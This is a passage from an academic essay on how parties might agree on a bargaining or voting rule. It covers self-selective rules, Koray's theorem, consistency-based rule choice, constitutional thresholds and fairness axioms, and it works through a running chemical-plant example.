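The parties could also ask someone else to choose the rule. Border and Segal (1995), in *Preferences Over Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found a set of axioms on a person's ranking of bargaining rules under which everyone ranks the Nash rule first. They suggested that bargainers might therefore be able to agree on which rule to use.

*Preferences over Solutions to the Bargaining Problem* (Border and Segal 1997), the published version, identifies mixture symmetry as the key axiom. If two rules are equally good, then using each with probability one half is at least as good as any other mixture of the two. Suppose one rule would give the operator and the residents (15, 15) and another would give them (30, 7.5). An arbitrator who ranks rules by the product of the two payoffs values both at 225. An even mixture gives (22.5, 11.25), whose product of about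 253 is the highest of any mixture, as the axiom requires. Mixtures of one quarter and three quarters give about 246, whichever rule gets the larger share.

An arbitrator who looks only at the smaller gain can violate the axiom. Rules that give (27, 10) and (10, 15) are equally good to this arbitrator, since the smaller gain is 10 under each. An even mixture raises the smaller gain to 12.5, but using the second rule three quarters of the time raises it to 13.75. An arbitrator who ranks rules by the sum of the gains satisfies the axiom, because all mixtures of two equally good rules have the same sum. Border and Segal's other axioms must therefore exclude the utilitarian rule.

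The agreement Border and Segal describe holds only among people who accept all the axioms. The 1995 paper has a second set of axioms, which they also call appealing, and under which the best rule is instead one they named the weighted linear solution. An arbitrator who accepts Harsanyi's premises wouldn't judge rules by the product. Such an arbitrator maximises expected utility and therefore can't prefer a mixture of two equally good rules to both of them, as an arbitrator who judges by the product does.

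Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, points out that Border and Segal keep the disagreement point fixed, but sometimes nobody knows what disagreement would mean. His example is two roommates who must go on living together whether or not they agree on house rules. He selects the agreement and the reference point together, as the pair that maximizes the product of the two parties' utility differences between them. At the plant, this would select the present controller as the reference point, because it is the worst outcome for both sides, and the agreement would be the one the Nash rule already picks. Vartiainen's method would matter more if the residents and the operator had different worst outcomes.

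### Choosing the mechanism

The operator would do best under Chun's mechanism and the residents under its egalitarian variant. If they judge mechanisms by results, they will disagree about which to use and need another rule to choose one, so the regress starts again. Agreeing to play van Damme's game is the same as agreeing to the Nash rule if both parties can work out the game's result.

They could instead look for a mechanism that is fair in itself. Van Damme's has some appeal because it holds people to their own principles. Anna can hardly complain about being limited to 4/3 of a litre when that is her fair share under her own rule.

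Anna can still complain about the second round. On her view, a fair share depends on the most that each person could have had, and she could have had two litres. The second round is played as if 4/3 were the most she could have had, when it is only the most she promised to take. The operator had the same complaint about Zeuthen's bargaining process, in which its first claim of 40 stopped counting once it dropped that claim. If Anna is right that the lost possibilities should still count, she has a good reason to refuse van Damme's game. If she is wrong, she had no good reason to name the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in the first place. She and Ben therefore have to settle whether those possibilities count before they can agree to play, and that is the question on which their two rules differ.

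## Can parties agree on a rule when they can foresee what each rule will give them?

People who can work out what a rule will give them can judge the rule by that alone. If they do, they have an outcome-induced preference over rules, meaning that they prefer one rule to another exactly when they prefer the option the first returns in the case at hand to the option the second returns. At the chemical plant, the operator ranks the rules in the order utilitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash, maximin, and the residents rank them in the reverse order.

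Two parties always disagree like this if every rule returns an efficient option, because if both preferred one rule's result to another's, the other result would be inefficient. The operator and the residents can therefore agree to discard an inefficient rule, such as one that keeps the present controller unless everybody has the same favourite specification. But they can't both prefer one of the four rules to another. In a larger group, a majority may prefer one of these rules to another, but not everyone will.

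Real voters seem to judge rules in much the same way. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, cite research from 2015 and 2020 showing that in many real cases voters prefer the voting rules that help their favourite candidate.

### Losers have a reason to reopen the rules

The political scientist William Riker warned that moving the argument from outcomes to rules does not end it. Theorists had spent a generation looking for outcomes that people's preferences would keep in place, and had found that they rarely exist. Because institutions last longer, *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker, 1980) recommended studying them instead. But Riker called them "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". If rules are only tastes that have hardened, people who lose under a rule will object to it for the same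 reason they object to its result.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, note that losers can act on that quarrel by proposing new options, changing the terms of the debate, pressing for different rules, taking the decision elsewhere or leaving. An operator that lost under maximin could do any of these, for example by drafting a fifth specification, asking a national regulator to decide instead of the town, or closing the plant.

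Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, uses the United States Senate to show how hard it is to keep a dispute over the rules within the rules. From 1949, at the start of almost every Congress, senators proposed changing the rule on ending debates. They kept failing because that same rule required a supermajority to end debate on their proposal.

Shepsle then imagines a majority leader who declares that each Senate is a new body and can adopt its rules by a simple majority. The minority leader answers that only a third of the senators have just faced election, so the Senate is the same body as before and its old rules still apply. To settle this, the Senate needs to know which rules govern a motion to change the rules. In the story, the presiding officer sides with the majority leader, and a simple majority backs that decision and then rewrites the rules. Shepsle concludes that a self-governing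 group cannot commit itself to its own rules. The residents should likewise expect that an operator that accepts maximin today cannot commit itself to keeping it, unless somebody else can enforce the agreement.

### Does a rule choose itself?

A weaker requirement than agreement is that a rule should pass its own test. The economist Semih Koray proposed using a rule to choose among several rules, including itself, when everyone ranks the rules by the outcomes they would produce. A self-selecting rule picks itself. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, say that a rule that fails this test "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

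All four rules pass at the plant because each returns a different one of the four specifications. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters and four candidates in which four well-known voting methods each elect a different candidate, so each method also picks itself.

The test can tell rules apart when the menu of rules doesn't cover all the options. Suppose the parties drop the utilitarian rule from the menu but keep S1 on the list of specifications. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still picks S2 from the specifications. When the parties use it to choose among the three remaining rules, however, the most the operator can get is 27:

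| Rule on the menu | Operator's gain | Residents' gain | Operator's fraction of 27 | Residents' fraction of 15 | Smaller fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 27 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nash | 20 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.93 | **0.74** |
| Maximin | 15 | 15 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore picks the Nash rule instead of itself.

This happens whenever two parties have only those two rules on the menu, the results differ and lotteries are not allowed. Write $(a_o, a_r)$ for the gains of the operator and the residents under one rule and $(b_o, b_r)$ for their gains under the other, and suppose the first is better for the operator. The most each side can get is then $a_o$ and $b_r$. The smaller fraction is $a_r/b_r$ under the first rule and $b_o/a_o$ under the second, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the first when

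$$\frac{a_r}{b_r} > \frac{b_o}{a_o}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad a_o a_r > b_o b_r.$$

With only two efficient options, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the one with the larger product of the parties' gains, as Zeuthen's bargainers did. The Nash rule's result has the largest product of all, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule always picks it when used to choose between the two rules' results.

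A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could object to taking each side's best result from the menu of rules, because the operator could have gained 40 from the plant whichever rules are under discussion. If we keep 40 and 15 as the best results, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects itself from every menu. Anna made the same complaint about the second round of van Damme's game, and it seems reasonable here too.

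The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules pass without any such repair. Each picks the option with the most of a fixed quantity, so no other rule's result can have more of it. We therefore can't use the test to choose among them. Bad rules pass for the same reason, including one that picks the option with the *smallest* sum of utilities and one that always gives the operator its favourite.

### Koray's theorem

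The plant's rules use numerical utilities, but voters usually give only rankings, and rules that use rankings find the test much harder to pass. Koray (2000), in *Self-selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, considered rules that return one option from any set of strict rankings and satisfy three conditions:

- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all options alike, whatever their names.
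- **Unanimity:** if everybody ranks the same option first, the rule picks it.
- **Universal self-selection:** the rule picks itself whatever people's rankings are, and whichever finite set of other neutral rules is on the menu.

With three or more options, the only rules that satisfy all three conditions are dictatorships, which always return the same person's favourite. People are indifferent between two rules on the menu that return the same option, but these ties don't explain the result, because Koray counts a rule as self-selecting if it picks itself under at least one way of breaking them.

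*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives an example in which voters using an ordinary rule would choose a different rule over it. Five voters rank four options, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. Three put *x* first and *y* second, while the other two put *y* first and *x* last. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, picks *x*. The Borda count picks *y*, which nobody ranks below second. If the voters then use the Borda count to choose between these two rules, it amounts to a majority vote because there are only two options. Plurality wins, since three of the five voters prefer *x*.

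With other rankings, voters who use plurality to choose a rule can choose the Borda count instead. Two voters put *x* first, while the other three put it last and split their first places among *y*, *z* and *w*. Plurality picks *x* and the Borda count picks *y*, so those three vote for the Borda count.

The same idea leads to the theorem. Suppose a rule picks *x* from a list and a rival rule picks *y*. If people must choose between only these two rules, they rank them exactly as they rank *x* and *y*. To pick itself, the rule must therefore pick *x* when the only options are *x* and *y*. For each other option on the list, some neutral rule picks it, so the original rule must also pick *x* over each of them in a two-way choice. Removing losing options therefore can never change the winner, which is a form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

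Majority voting can't meet this requirement when preferences form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, another ranks them *y*, *z*, *x* and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each by two votes to one. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters prefer another, and some rival rule would have picked it. A dictatorship meets the requirement because it counts only one voter's preferences. Koray proves that, for neutral and unanimous rules, universal self-selection is equivalent to independence together with the Pareto principle, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem.

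The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules escape because they use the sizes of the parties' gains, which rankings leave out. Anyone who relies on this escape has to measure those gains and, for the utilitarian and maximin rules, compare them between people.

### Ways round the theorem

Koray's test allows any number of rivals on the menu, but countries usually vote on one change at a time. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives three examples. Switzerland adopted proportional representation in 1918 with 66.8% of the vote, New Zealand replaced first-past-the-post in 1993 with 53.6%, and the United Kingdom kept it in 2011 with 67.9%. The paper therefore tests each rule against one rival at a time. This test is exactly as demanding as Koray's, so dictatorships are the only neutral and unanimous rules that pass. The argument above suggests why, since it never needed more than two rules on the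 menu.

The paper finds an exception when there is always a strong Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote. In that case, the only self-selecting rule among neutral and unanimous rules that treat voters alike is the one that picks this winner. If the plant has one operator and nine residents with a vote each, S4 is the Condorcet winner, and nine of the ten voters would also keep the majority rule that selects it. The operator has no more reason to accept that rule than to accept S4. If each side has one vote, every contest is a tie and there is no Condorcet winner.

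Koray and Slinko instead restrict the rival rules. They point out that Koray's test includes rules that no society would consider, and that his proof needs rivals that return inefficient options. If a constitution allows only rules that always return efficient options, two kinds of rule pass the test. One is dictatorship. The other, which they call Pareto anti-dictatorship, always returns the efficient option that one fixed voter likes least.

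They argue that an anti-dictatorship of this kind gives nobody an unfair advantage and depends on everyone's opinion, because everyone's rankings determine which options are efficient. That argument is unconvincing at the plant. If the named voter is the operator, the rule returns S4, so the residents get what they would get as dictators. If the named voter is one of the nine residents, it returns S1, which nine of the ten people rank last.

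Their more general result covers other constitutions, but only those that never rule out an option somebody ranks first. This is awkward for safety, since people may want a constitution in order to exclude somebody's favourite. A law that banned S1 because of the risk of a leak would exclude the operator's favourite, so their theorem wouldn't apply.

*Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) requires only that a rule pick some member of its own family of rules, not necessarily itself. Even so, apart from the family of all neutral rules, a family meets this requirement only if every member is a dictatorship or always returns one person's least favourite option.

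The paper then weakens the requirement again. Many families of scoring rules now pass, provided each place in a ranking earns more points than the place below it, as in the Borda count. The family of rules that return efficient options and the family based on Condorcet winners both fail, although only the Condorcet rule passed the test with a strong Condorcet winner. When small changes to a test change which rules pass, passing is weak evidence that a rule is good.

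### Can the regress end?

Suzuki and Horita's condition for a harmless regress is that every chain of rules leads to the same outcome. The four rules at the plant failed this condition, but a smaller set can satisfy it.

Suppose the parties have narrowed the menu to the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules. Applied directly, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects S2 and the Nash rule selects S3. But if the parties use either rule to choose between the two, it selects the Nash rule, which leads to S3. Adding further levels doesn't change this, so the parties don't have to agree on which rule should choose the rule.

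Adding maximin to the menu undoes part of this. One level up, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules still lead to S3, but maximin picks itself and leads to S4, as it does at every higher level. If the utilitarian rule is also on the menu, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks itself again, and all four specifications are possible again. An operator who foresaw this would insist on including the utilitarian rule to keep S2 possible, even if it never expected the residents to accept the rule. The residents would want to exclude it, so the parties would disagree about the menu.

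The economist Nicolas Houy, as Koray and Slinko describe his work, instead assumes that people ignore the immediate results and rank rules by their intrinsic value. For example, some voters might object to dictatorship on ethical grounds even if they would be the dictator. Koray and Slinko think that immediate results can't be ignored completely and expect a future theory to combine the two approaches.

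Preferences of Houy's kind could stop the regress if people shared them. An operator that objects to dictatorship on ethical grounds would give up the rule that serves it best, which neither self-selection nor bargaining would make it do. But the objection doesn't help choose among the utilitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and maximin rules, since none of them is a dictatorship. The parties might also stop ranking rules by results if they didn't yet know which cases the rule would decide.

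### Choosing the rule that gives the steadiest answer

Berker and colleagues don't ask people which rule they prefer. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, looks for the rule whose result would change least if somebody collected the preferences again. Since there is usually only one set of preferences, it simulates a second one:

1. Divide the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups separately, and count the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings put in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half.
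3. Repeat this for many random divisions, and pick the rule with the smallest average disagreement.

Without further conditions, a rule that ignores the voters and always returns the same ranking would win, since its results never differ. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring neutrality and equal treatment of voters. They count ties as partial disagreements because a rule that declared every option equal would otherwise win too.

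Suppose a third of the voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, a third rank them *a*, *c*, *b* and a third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Each option is ranked last equally often, so a rule that counts last places tends to produce opposite rankings in the two groups. On average, these rankings disagree on at least 1.5 of the three pairs. Under plurality, the average is at most about 1.3 pairs when there are six or more voters, so the method picks plurality.

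Berker and colleagues also prove that their consistency method can distinguish between rules that give the same result. Suppose voters know their favourite option but rank the rest at random, and the random parts cancel out over the whole electorate. Every rule that awards points for places then returns the same ranking, so choosing the rule whose result gives voters the most total utility leaves these rules tied. Within a random half of the votes, though, the random parts no longer cancel, and plurality is the only one of these rules they don't affect. The consistency method therefore picks plurality if the electorate is large enough.

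In tests on real votes from 25 American municipal elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking in both groups every time in 21 of the elections, but it wasn't always the same rule. Instant-runoff voting, which all of these cities used, was sometimes the least consistent of the rules tested. For reviews of 119 proposals for telescope time, ranking by average score was the most consistent, with 36% of the maximum possible disagreement, compared with 44% for ranking by lowest score.

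The 2026 conference version of *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* presents the method as useful for developing and evaluating AI agents. Developers often train models on the judgements of a limited group of raters but want the models to suit a much larger public. If a different sample of raters would have led to a different model, the choice of raters has had too much influence. The method addresses this problem well.

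However, consistency is not a standard of fairness, and applying the method to the plant shows why. Suppose there are ten people with the gains in the table, and a unit counts the same for everyone. In one case there are nine residents and one operator, and in the other there are nine owners, each with the operator's gains, and one resident. When the ten are divided into groups, the group containing the one person whose gains differ will also contain some of the other nine, except in rare divisions that affect all four rules equally.

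| Rule | One operator, nine residents: do the two groups' rankings match? | Nine owners, one resident: do the two groups' rankings match? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Always | Never: all six pairs are reversed |
| Utilitarian | Only if at least six residents are in the operator's group | Always |
| Nash | Only if at least five residents are in the operator's group | Only if at least five owners are in the resident's group |
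| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Never: three of six pairs are reversed | Never: three of six pairs are reversed |

The method picks maximin in the first case, which leads to S4, and the utilitarian rule in the second, which leads to S1. Both times it picks the rule that matches the larger side's ranking, whichever side the odd one out joins and however much the smaller side loses. The two fairness conditions, neutrality and equal treatment of voters, come from the restriction on which rules may compete, not from the search for consistency.

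If there is one person on each side, the method gives no basis for choosing among the four rules. Whenever the two people end up in different groups, every rule returns the operator's ranking for one group and the residents' ranking for the other, so all four are equally inconsistent.

Berker and colleagues hope that a fixed method for picking rules will stop a powerful actor, such as an incumbent seeking re-election, from changing the rules for its own benefit. The method would remove one opportunity to do this, but somebody still has to draw up the list of candidate rules. The method also treats people's stated preferences as fixed, which Berker and colleagues name as a main limitation. An operator facing nine residents could foresee that the method would pick maximin, which would give it a reason to misstate its gains or oppose using the method.

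## Does agreement come easier before the cases are known?

The operator and the residents disagree about rules because each can work out which specification a rule will return. That would be harder if the rule had to cover decisions nobody has seen yet. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) rely on this uncertainty in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. The people they describe know who they are and what they want, but can't predict which side they will be on in later decisions. Each expects to win some decisions and lose others, so nobody gains by backing a rule that serves one class or group. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules of a game before they play it.

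In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Brennan and Buchanan trace this veil of uncertainty to two features of rules. Rules are general, so a dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might still support ending political interference in all prices, because the effect on his own wealth is harder to foresee. Rules also last, and a balanced-budget rule for a single year would hardly be a rule. Unlike the ignorance of Rawls's parties, this uncertainty comes from the proposal and grows as the proposal covers more cases over a longer time.

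### The plant as a series of decisions

Suppose the plant will need many specifications over the years. Some concern production, and the operator and the residents have the gains in the original table. Others concern waste heat that the plant pipes to the residents' homes. There the roles swap, so that S1 gives the residents 40 and the operator 2. Let *p* be the share of decisions that favour the operator. If the parties apply one rule to every decision, their average gains (operator, residents) are:

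| Rule | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | **21, 21** | **24.8, 17.2** | 28.6, 13.4 | 36.2, 5.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 18.5, 18.5 | 20.2, 16.8 | 21.9, 15.1 | 25.3, 11.7 |
| Nash | 17, 17 | 17.6, 16.4 | **18.2, 15.8** | 19.4, 14.6 |
| Maximin | 15, 15 | 15, 15 | 15, 15 | **15, 15** |

Bold marks the residents' favourite. The operator prefers the utilitarian rule in every column. The residents also prefer it from *p* = 0.5 until *p* passes about 0.62. They then prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule over a very short range, the Nash rule up to about 0.83, and maximin beyond that. So the parties can agree on a rule even if one is favoured somewhat more often than the other, as long as the difference is not large.

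The residents' figures at *p* = 0.9 match those Harsanyi's observer reached with a one-in-ten chance of being the operator. But here each party adds up only its own gains, so nobody has to compare being the operator with being a resident. The parties still need an exchange rate to apply the utilitarian rule. If a unit of the residents' gain counted as much as six units of the operator's, the residents would average 27.5 at *p* = 0.5 and the operator 8.5. The residents would like that rate, but the operator would want the opposite one. Uncertainty about the cases therefore removes the dispute over rules only if the parties have already settled the rate.

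They may also not know *p*. Suppose each side knows only that between 30% and 70% of decisions will favour it, and judges each rule by its worst case. The utilitarian rule then guarantees 13.4, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 15.1, the Nash rule 15.8 and maximin 15. Both sides still agree, but they now choose the Nash rule. Brennan and Buchanan expect this sort of caution. They argue that almost everyone would reject a scheme that picked one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison, even though everyone would have the same chance of being picked.

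The parties could also apply a rule once to the whole series. At *p* = 0.5 all four rules would then choose S1 for every decision and give each side 21, so the parties wouldn't need to agree on a rule. At *p* = 0.9 the rules differ again. If the parties must choose one specification for all production decisions and one for all heating decisions, the Nash rule gives the residents an average of 13, less than the 14.6 they would get case by case. Maximin gives the operator 18.2 and the residents 16.6, both above 15. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a general result for rules that always pick efficient options and don't change their choice when an option they would not have picked is withdrawn. Among these, only utilitarian and egalitarian rules never leave a party worse off for having settled matters in advance.

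### How long must the series be?

If someone could enforce the agreement, it could hold even if it covered only one decision. Without enforcement, as Binmore argued, the losing side may want to reopen it. A longer series of decisions helps because the losing side then has a reason to keep the agreement.

Suppose a party can insist on S4 when a decision goes against it, but both sides will then use maximin for good. At *p* = 0.5, a party that insists gains 13 immediately (15 instead of 2) and loses an average of 6 on each later decision, so it does better to keep the agreement if it expects at least three more decisions. At *p* = 0.6, the residents lose only 2.2 on each later decision, so they do better to keep the agreement only if they expect at least six more.

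The parties also can't know which decision will be the last. If they did, the side that lost the last one would insist on S4, since it would have nothing more to lose. The side that lost the decision before that would then have nothing to lose either, and so on back to the first decision, so the agreement would collapse.

The results also even out over a long series. At *p* = 0.5, there is about a 17% chance that a given party would have done better under maximin over ten decisions. The chance falls to about 6% over 20 decisions and below 2% over 50.

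### One decision that cannot be undone

These figures assume that all the decisions matter equally. Suppose there are nine ordinary decisions, each equally likely to favour either side, and a tenth that will certainly favour the operator. The residents stop preferring the utilitarian rule once the tenth matters about 2.8 times as much as an ordinary one. Their preference therefore depends on each side's share of the total stakes. An operator that wins half the decisions, including the only one that could contaminate the groundwater, has won much more than half of those stakes.

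If nobody can foresee which side the large decision will favour, the parties can still agree beforehand, but the agreement is harder to keep. With stakes twenty times the ordinary size, the losing side does better by keeping its word than by insisting on S4 only if it expects at least 44 more ordinary decisions. And if the decision is irreversible, the losing side can't reopen it once the winner has acted.

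Buchanan and Tullock expected people to treat such decisions differently. In their account, raising the number of votes required for collective action lowers the expected cost of decisions that others impose on you but raises the cost of reaching agreement, steeply so near unanimity. People choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. Where a decision could do severe damage, they want near-unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock cite zoning rules under which changing the use of a plot may require near-consensus among the neighbouring owners.

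That seems a sensible way to treat a dangerous specification, but it gives up most of what the veil of uncertainty offered. With two parties, unanimity gives each a veto, so the operator and the residents are back to the bargaining they started with.

### Why simple majority?

Many groups vote yes or no on proposals instead of adding up utilities, and the same argument applies to their choice of threshold. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considers a committee member who doesn't yet know what proposals will come up. The rule can frustrate this member by blocking a change they want or by passing one they oppose. Rae assumes that:

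- each member is equally likely to vote yes or no on any proposal;
- members vote independently of one another;
- every issue matters equally;
- an unwanted change is exactly as bad as an unwanted status quo.

In a committee of five, a member can expect these results in every 32 votes:

| Yes votes needed | Wanted change blocked | Unwanted change passed | Member gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|
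| 1 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | **22** |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 17 |

Taylor's *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969) proves that simple majority does better than any other threshold, except that in a committee of even size, requiring exactly half the votes does equally well in the simplest version of the model. Simple majority does best because it always satisfies at least as many people as it disappoints. It therefore maximises the number of satisfied members, and under Rae's assumptions every member is equally likely to be among them.

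For safety, the assumption about unwanted change is the doubtful one. If an unwanted change is more than 1.5 times as bad as an unwanted status quo, each member of the committee of five prefers a threshold of four votes. If it is more than four times as bad, each prefers unanimity. So someone who thinks a new hazard is much worse than a missed improvement should want a high threshold, even without knowing what proposals are coming.

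When some issues matter more to people than others, majority rule can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three neighbours often split two to one, and whoever is outvoted cares three times as much as each of the other two. Over three split votes, a neighbour can expect to gain 1 twice and lose 3 once, so all three would do better by tossing a coin whenever they aren't unanimous. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) show in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that choosing at random unless the majority is large enough can be better for everybody when minorities care more. If each person's preferences, including how strongly they care, are independent of the others', simple majority remains best.

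### Societies that vote on their own threshold

Members are interchangeable in Rae's model, but in Barberà and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2004), each voter has a personal probability of favouring change over the status quo. Voters know these probabilities when they choose a threshold, but they don't yet know how they will vote on any proposal. The choice makes a difference only at this stage, because once people know how they will vote, supporters of a change who have enough votes to lower the threshold also have enough to pass the change itself.

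A voter's favourite threshold is the smallest *k* for which, if exactly *k* people wanted a change, the voter would probably be one of them. Barberà and Jackson prove that preferences over thresholds are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes a threshold less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Voters who more often favour change want lower thresholds.

A voter's preferred rule depends on how their chance of wanting change compares with other voters' chances. If everyone had only a 1% chance of wanting any given change, they would all still choose simple majority, because each would probably be on the larger side.

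A threshold is self-stable if no other threshold can win the votes the current one requires to replace it. This condition is easier to satisfy than Koray's test, which only dictatorships pass, because the current rule survives unless enough people vote against it. Even so, some societies have no self-stable threshold. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, three with a ½ probability of favouring change, one with ⅜ and one with 3/16. The voters' favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

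| Current threshold | Who votes to change it | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone, to raise it | 5 |
| 2 | The two voters least likely to favour change, to raise it to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | The three voters most likely to favour change, to lower it to 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Everyone but the voter least likely to favour change, to lower it to 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Everyone, to lower it | 5 |

Each proposal gets enough votes to pass, so the society would go back and forth between 2 and 3 for ever.

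The remedy is a constitution with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is self-stable in every society. There is always somebody who doesn't want to raise the threshold and somebody who doesn't want to lower it, so no change can be unanimous.

A more familiar combination, a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds to change that rule, can fail. In a group of 16 where 11 people nearly always favour change and five almost never do, the 11 would vote to lower the ordinary threshold, and they have more than the two thirds of votes needed to do so. California had the thresholds the wrong way round, requiring a two-thirds vote to pass school bonds but only a simple majority to change that requirement. In 2000 voters lowered the bond threshold to 55%, with 53.4%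 in favour.

A second threshold protects the first only if ordinary votes can't bypass it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) points out that ordinary voting rules usually also cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and that whoever controls these can make the higher threshold ineffective. At the plant, an operator that couldn't change the rule for adopting specifications might still appoint the inspectors who interpret them.

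### People who always lose

This argument depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis "has little relevance" to a society sharply divided into lasting groups that form predictable coalitions, if one coalition already has the advantage when the constitution is written. They add that the analysis still applies to very different groups as long as people can move between them. But residents seldom become operators, and at *p* = 0.9 they can predict the results nearly as well as if they knew each case.

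Self-stability doesn't protect lasting minorities either. Suppose the operator and nine residents each have one vote on proposals to loosen the plant's specification. The operator favours 90% of the proposals and each resident favours 10%. All nine residents prefer simple majority to any other threshold, so that rule is self-stable. Yet the operator gets its way only about one time in ten, when it too opposes the proposal.

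In a note, Rae considers dividing the community as a way out, but he objects that a separated minority may lack the resources to carry out policies that the larger community would have adopted. The operator and the residents couldn't separate without moving the plant or the town.

They could instead put more decisions under the same rule, as Brennan and Buchanan's point about generality suggests. If nine of ten plant decisions favour the operator, adding five others with similar stakes that favour the residents, on local roads or taxes for example, would bring *p* down to 0.6. Both sides would then prefer the utilitarian rule, which would give the operator an average gain of 24.8 and the residents 17.2, compared with 15 each from using maximin throughout. But the town would need to have five such decisions to make, and the operator would have to lose as much from them as the residents lose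 from the plant decisions.

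## Is it easier to agree on fairness axioms than on a rule?

The operator and the residents could set the rules aside and discuss which general properties, or axioms, any acceptable rule should have. Nash introduced this method to bargaining theory in 1950, when he listed a few axioms and proved that only one rule satisfies them all. If the parties found the axioms easier to accept than the rule, they could agree on the axioms and use the proof to identify the rule.

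### The axioms behind each rule

Three of the axioms, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, have already appeared as conditions in van Damme's game. The others concern what happens when the list of options changes:

- **Contraction independence:** if some options are withdrawn and the chosen one is still available, the choice stays the same. Nash's followers often call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the name Arrow used for a different condition.
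- **Individual monotonicity:** if new options appear and the other party's best possible result is unchanged, a party doesn't end up with less.
- **Strong monotonicity:** nobody ever ends up with less because new options appear.

For two parties who can draw lots, the four rules compare like this:

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Maximin, applied to gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
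| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak form only |
| Symmetry | Yes, with a tie-breaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes |

The weak form of efficiency forbids only agreements that could be improved for both parties at once.

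Kıbrıs sets out the theorems. The Nash rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. If we replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. Kalai's 1977 theorem shows that maximin is the only rule that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and a weaker form of scale invariance, under which adding a constant to all of a party's utilities makes no difference.

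Anna and Ben's water illustrates how the proofs work. They have two litres, and Ben can carry only one. If he could carry both, the problem would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry would require a litre each. His limit rules out some splits but not that one, so contraction independence requires the same split, which the Nash rule also chooses. Other problems have to be rescaled before they fit inside a symmetric one, so the proof also needs scale invariance.

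The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from a smaller problem. Suppose Ben's bottle leaks, so that once it holds two thirds of a litre, three litres spill for every litre that stays in. Anna can still get at most two litres and Ben at most one. If we measure each person's share as a fraction of their maximum, the problem is symmetric, so by the axioms each gets two thirds of their maximum, which is 4/3 litres for Anna and 2/3 for Ben. Mending the bottle makes more splits possible without changing either maximum, so by individual monotonicity neither person can lose. The old split is still efficient, so neither can gain without the other losing, and the split must stay the same.

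The Nash rule gives the same split while the bottle leaks, but gives them a litre each once it is mended. Anna loses a third of a litre because of a repair, which seems unfair to her. Ben can answer that the leak only held him back, so he should gain when it is gone. He can also complain that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him less than a litre because he can't carry two, although nobody proposed that he carry two. If he could, it would give him the full litre. Both complaints seem reasonable, and no rule can satisfy both people if they also insist on the other three axioms.

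The theorems assume that the parties can draw lots, but the chemical plant's four specifications come without lotteries. The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules still satisfy contraction independence, because each picks the option that maximizes a fixed quantity. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule no longer satisfies monotonicity. If the list were only S1, S3 and S4, it would pick S3. Adding S2 moves the choice to S2 and leaves the residents 4 worse off, although the operator's best result is 40 in both cases. Maximin also violates monotonicity, because adding S4 to a list of the other three leaves the operator 5 worse off. The best-known argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore doesn't apply to the plant as it stands.

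### Why axioms might be easier to accept

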